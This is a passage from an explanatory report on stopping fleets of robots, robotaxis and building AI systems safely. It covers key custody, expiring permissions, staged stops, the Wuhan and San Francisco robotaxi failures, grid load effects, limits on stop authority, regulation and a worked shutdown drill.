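The hardest question in RAND's proposal is who holds the keys. Police officers would need to stop an unfamiliar robot within seconds, which favours one key that works on every make. But thousands of officers would then carry equipment containing that key, and a thief who extracted it could stop robots anywhere in the country. It would be safer to give each police device its own short-lived credential, valid only in one district, and make robots reject commands sent from more than about 100 metres away. Even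 this version would need trials, because measuring the distance to a transmitter securely is harder than receiving its signal. Until those trials have been run, a receiver that accepts commands only from the site's own staff is the better choice for warehouses and hospitals.

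## Stopping a whole fleet

One driverless car that stops in a traffic lane delays the drivers behind it, but a hundred stopping at once can close a ring road to ambulances. An operator stopping a fleet has to decide how to send the stop command, how many machines to stop at a time, and whether to stop each machine completely or only its AI functions.

### Commands, heartbeats and waves

The most direct method is a central command. The fleet backend sends a signed message to every machine on its register, and each machine enters its safe state and replies. This takes seconds but works only on connected machines.

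A fleet can also use a slower kind of heartbeat, a signed permission to work that expires. If each robot's permission lasts ten minutes and a server renews it every minute, the operator can stop the fleet by ending the renewals. Even a robot in a basement without a signal then stops within ten minutes. However, the whole fleet also stops if the server is down for longer than that.

Stop commands and expiring permissions work well together. If 97 per cent of 10,000 robots are online, a command stops 9,700 of them within seconds, and the other 300 stop when their permissions expire.

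| Choice | What it needs from the network | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Central command | A link to every machine at the moment of the stop | It misses offline machines, and a mistaken or forged command stops healthy ones |
| Missing heartbeat | A link that works nearly all the time | An outage stops healthy machines, and a hijacked machine may ignore the expiry |
| All machines at once | Capacity for thousands of messages together | Stopped machines block roads or upset the power grid |
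| Waves | A backend that works until the last wave | Dangerous machines keep running while they wait |
| Whole machine | Nothing after the stop arrives | Recovery may need a visit to each machine |
| AI functions only | A way to cut off the AI, wherever it runs | The fallback may be out of date, or an intruder may control the layers below the AI |

Stopping every machine at once makes sense if machines are injuring people or infecting each other. Stopping them in waves is better if the stop itself would do harm. To keep a backend failure from interrupting the waves, the operator can send the whole schedule in one signed message. For example, robots whose serial numbers end in 0 stop immediately, those ending in 1 stop two minutes later, and so on. The last of the ten waves then stops after 18 minutes even if the backend has crashed.

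Stopping only the AI functions suits buildings, where a local schedule can take over from the optimiser. A driverless car has no such fallback, and it needs much of its AI to find a gap in traffic and pull over. If an operator switches off the AI first, the car will be left in its lane. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that the usual example of a "minimal risk condition", the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue, has always been a stop on the shoulder or otherwise out of traffic.

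### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some cars stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, and other vehicles ran into several of them. Police reported no injuries.

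During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, the car doors still opened, but some passengers did not dare step out into traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a man whose car stopped on an elevated road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, he received an automated message citing a "network issue", and the car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

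Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another, in 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), said the system kept cutting off his SOS calls and that he had to ring customer service more than 20 times. The help desk was probably too small to handle a hundred stranded cars at once.

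The cause is still disputed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states the broken link as fact without naming a source. An unnamed source cited by Carscoops (2026) says that Baidu's engineers commanded the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which draws on Nikkei Asia and Reuters, calls this command the investigators' preliminary finding and adds that the engineers had no authorisation. According to NOWnews, a final report was expected by the end of May.

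The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had published the cause by late July, and FintecDaily found nothing new in September. If the link broke, the cars needed to be able to operate for longer without it. If engineers sent a command, Baidu needed a rule preventing any one team from stopping a hundred cars on its own. Other operators should guard against both possibilities. In either case, the cars should have left the traffic lanes before they stopped.

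Reports disagree on the size of the failure. 凤凰网 gives 80 to 100 stopped cars and Carscoops about 200. 星島頭條's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400 cars, but The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts it at more than 1,000. Depending on which figures are right, the failure stopped between about 8 per cent of the fleet (80 of 1,000) and half of it (200 of 400). The low figure would suggest a fault limited to some cars, such as those running one software version or using one part of the network.

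### The halt to new permits

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. On 14 April, China's industry ministry publicly ordered local governments to inspect their road tests, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, in a story carried by The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could keep running their existing cars but could not add more, start new tests or enter new cities.

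The evidence for this halt is weaker than for the inspections because Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Bloomberg's sources said in July that some cities had resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June.

By early August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan, though FintecDaily reports that some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August the company updated its terms of service, which now list network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride.

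### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counts Wuhan as the second mass robotaxi failure in just under four months. The first began with a fire at a substation in San Francisco. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the power cut started at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars.

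Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can cross without help, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

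Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to have them taken off the road. He said the company complied but should have been more proactive.

Waymo then sent its fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should prevent many of the requests, but it also removes some human checks. Waymo's account does not include how often staff had corrected the cars, so outsiders can't judge how much those checks improved safety.

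Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable" and a preview of what an earthquake would do. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, said that California loses power all the time. Their criticism is fair, because Waymo had planned for a single car reaching a dark junction but not for hundreds of cars doing so at once.

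Experts also told Axios that they suspected the blackout had disrupted the mobile network, cutting cars off from remote staff. Waymo mentions only the backlog in its account. Hiring more staff would shorten a backlog but could not help a car without a signal.

### How quickly a help desk fails

A simple calculation shows how such a backlog forms (the numbers are invented). Take 800 cars that each send one request every two hours, and staff who need one minute per answer:

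800 / 2 = 400 requests an hour; 400 × 1/60 ≈ 6.7, or 7 staff busy

If a blackout makes each car send a request every ten minutes, the work rises twelvefold:

800 × 6 = 4,800 requests an hour; 4,800 × 1/60 = 80 staff busy

Suppose only ten people are on duty. Together they give ten answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 80 minutes. If a car drives for nine minutes between requests, it spends the other 71 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 90 cars are moving and 710 are stopped, many of them at junctions.

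Ten people can support 100 cars at this rate. If the operator sends the other 700 to park as soon as requests surge, almost as many cars keep moving as would otherwise, and the junctions stay clear. An operator should therefore calculate in advance how many cars its staff can support in an emergency, and start parking the rest before a queue forms.

Staff can also answer one question for many cars at once. If they confirm that all the traffic lights in a district are out, cars there no longer need to request help at each junction. Waymo's update appears to work this way. Borrowing staff from other cities also helps, unless the same emergency has hit those cities.

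### Buildings, inverters and the power grid

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Stopping a fleet of buildings suddenly cuts demand, which makes the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rise. Restarting the fleet makes demand jump, and the frequency falls.

Suppose 1,000 buildings each draw 200 kW for cooling and ventilation. If one command switches them all off, demand drops by 200 MW, and if they all restart together, it comes back as a 200 MW step. Before any reserves respond, the frequency changes at a rate of about:

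f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden change in power and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. For a small island grid with 50 Hz and 20,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy (an invented figure), the result is:

50 × 200 / (2 × 20,000) = 0.25 Hz per second

Without reserves, a restart would pull this grid from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in about four seconds. Grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically at 49 Hz. A national grid with ten times as much stored energy would have ten times as long to respond, but a jump in demand of this size could still overload local cables and transformers if the buildings were close together.

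Restarting a fleet of chillers can change the electrical load more than stopping it did. On a normal day, some chillers are idle at any moment because their buildings are cool enough. After two hours without cooling on a hot afternoon, every building is too warm and every chiller runs. Power engineers call this cold load pickup. If it raised the average draw to 300 kW per chiller, restarting 1,000 chillers at once would add 300 MW of load.

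Spreading the restart over an hour reduces it to a manageable slope:

200 MW / 60 minutes ≈ 3.3 MW a minute

As after an update, each building should restart after a random delay, which it should generate itself so that the method works even if the backend is down. The software must seed each building's random sequence differently, for instance with the building's serial number. Otherwise 1,000 copies of the same program might all generate the same delay.

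Solar inverters have the opposite effect because they supply power. If a maker switched off 300,000 home inverters that were each producing 10 kW, the grid would lose 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's grid normally holds reserves to cover. US agencies cited the risk of foreign firms turning off inverters remotely as one reason for the FCC import ban.

Germany once created a similar risk by requiring solar inverters to switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. As the number of solar panels grew, engineers realised that gigawatts of supply could disappear all at once. In 2012 the government ordered grid operators to have the setting changed on larger systems.

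An operator that finds malware in its solar inverters on a sunny afternoon should call the grid operator before stopping them. It may be safer to cut their remote connections and leave them generating, then switch them off in batches after dark, when the panels produce nothing.

### The stop command as a weapon

A stop command is useful to an attacker because every machine already obeys it. With one message, an attacker could do serious harm by stopping a city's robotaxis in the evening rush hour or its cooling systems on the hottest day of the year.

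RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) argues that the threat of disabling a country's transport could be enough to influence its government. After Ruter's test of a Yutong bus in Norway, Britain investigated the Yutong buses on its own roads. In January 2026 it concluded that someone could technically disable them remotely, but it found no evidence of sabotage and did not restrict purchases. Yutong calls such interference "technically impossible". Singapore's buses are not updated remotely, because authorised staff have to connect a cable to change their software.

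An operator can't remove the stop command, but it can limit how many machines one person, or an intruder with one stolen password, can stop. For example, a shift supervisor might be able to stop up to 50 machines alone but need a second person's approval to stop more. The backend should enforce these limits, and the machines should check the signatures themselves in case an intruder controls the backend. If Baidu's engineers did stop the cars in Wuhan, such a limit could have kept the mistake to a few dozen cars.

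The stop command should only be able to start a safe stop. Restarting should require separate keys, so that an attacker who steals the stop keys can't restart machines or cancel a genuine stop. Attackers may also send a false stop to make staff restart the fleet in a hurry, so the operator should check who sent the command before restarting anything.

### Who should hold the authority

The response times below are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared.

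| Who can stop the fleet | Response time | Main risk of abuse or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Minutes, if it monitors its machines day and night | One employee, thief or government could stop customers in many countries |
| Operator | Seconds to minutes | An insider could stop the fleet, or managers could delay because stopping costs money |
| Regulator | Hours, unless it has technical staff on call | Officials could misuse the power, or a thief could steal one key that works on many fleets |
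| Several jointly | Minutes if all are on call, longer otherwise | One person can't abuse it alone, but an absent or unwilling partner can block it |

The operator should usually be the one to order an immediate stop because it knows where its machines are and what they are doing. The maker may be the first to notice a fault that affects many operators, but it can't know that a particular robot is holding a door open for a patient. It can warn its customers and let them send the stop command. This doesn't work for home robots, whose owners may not read a warning for days, so the maker needs some power to stop those itself.

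Joint control involves a trade-off that an operator can calculate. Suppose three managers share the authority, and each has a 90 per cent chance of answering the phone within five minutes. The chance that enough of them answer is:

Any one of three: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9 per cent

Any two of three: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2 per cent

All three: 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent

Requiring two of three managers to approve a stop prevents one person from stopping the fleet alone, and fails about once in 36 attempts. Requiring all three would fail about once in four, which is too often for an emergency. These figures assume that the managers miss calls independently, but a blackout that takes down the mobile network may make all three unreachable. The site staff therefore need a way to stop the fleet that works without a phone.

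### Official stop powers

Most governments can suspend a company's permit, but this is too slow when a car is blocking an ambulance. During the San Francisco blackout, the mayor had to telephone the company. Since July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 has let emergency officials send a robotaxi company a message that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area.

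This divides authority sensibly, because officials know where the fire is and the company knows how to move its cars. The police also don't need a key that works on every vehicle, which they might need under RAND's proposal for shutdown receivers. But the law depends on the company's backend and its link to each car, and either could fail in the same disaster. Companies also have to verify that a message comes from an official, or a prankster could clear robotaxis from the city centre.

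China is trying to make self-driving cars less dependent on outside help. According to 凤凰网, the final draft of a mandatory national standard, ready in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to rely on its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. FintecDaily reports that a proposed revision of China's road traffic law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car is driving itself. This would give companies a reason to prevent another mass stop, but it would not help officials end one.

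The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. This gives the power to the operator's staff, not to the state. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A regulator should consider the same risk before ordering a halt to a model that runs in hospitals, lifts and delivery robots at the same time.

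A regulator should be able to order a stop and set a deadline, while the operator chooses the safe state and the sequence in which machines stop. The law could let the regulator act directly if the operator doesn't respond. It should also require a public report on every order, since a government could otherwise use the power against a company it dislikes or to halt transport during a protest.

### A shutdown drill

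Before the San Francisco blackout, Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, and his co-authors proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. Koopman suggests that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Other fleet operators could hold similar drills. In an invented example, an operator has 1,500 warehouse robots, 300 delivery robots and AI optimisers in 200 buildings. At three in the afternoon, the backend begins sending commands that nobody on the staff issued.

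The duty manager can stop a single site by herself. To stop the whole fleet, she needs approval from one of two colleagues. If neither answers within five minutes, she may stop the delivery robots by herself, because they operate among the public. The drill should include a day when she is ill and her deputy has to find the instructions.

Some machines are exempt from an immediate stop. Smoke fans and hospital ventilation keep running under local control while the operator disconnects the AI optimisers from all 200 buildings. A delivery robot on a pedestrian crossing finishes crossing before it stops. The operator has to write the list of exempt machines in advance and protect it like any other setting, because an intruder could add hijacked machines to it to keep them running. Exempt machines that can work without their remote connections should still be disconnected.

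Of the 1,800 robots, 1,740 reply that they have stopped. An intruder who controls a robot could fake its reply, so staff check each reply against separate evidence, such as a signal from the safety controller that the motors have no power, or a view from a warehouse camera. They confirm 1,722 of the replies this way and treat the other 18 robots as if they were still moving.

In each building, staff check that the optimiser's commands have gone from the controllers and that the fans follow the local schedule.

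**What to do about silence.** Sixty robots have not replied. The inventory shows that 38 are in storage without batteries, and 15 are in a basement with no signal, where their permissions to work will expire within ten minutes. Nobody can explain the remaining seven. Together with the 18 unconfirmed stops, this leaves 25 robots that someone must visit. Staff warn people at the last known locations first, then go there and press the stop buttons. If each visit takes 12 minutes, five people can finish in an hour:

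25 × 12 / 5 = 60 minutes

To recover, staff save the logs and find out how the false commands got into the backend before they restart anything. They then inspect each robot for damage, dropped loads and signs of tampering. At five minutes per robot, this takes 150 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of 15. The operator restarts ten robots, watches them for an hour, then restarts the rest site by site. The operator turns the optimisers back on last, within narrow limits, and restarts any stopped cooling at random times over an hour.

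The operator can't safely rehearse all of this on public roads, but it can stop one warehouse for real during a quiet shift and simulate the rest, including a surge of calls to the help desk. At least one drill should take place with the mobile network switched off, because staff who normally use a group chat will need another way to reach each other in a blackout.
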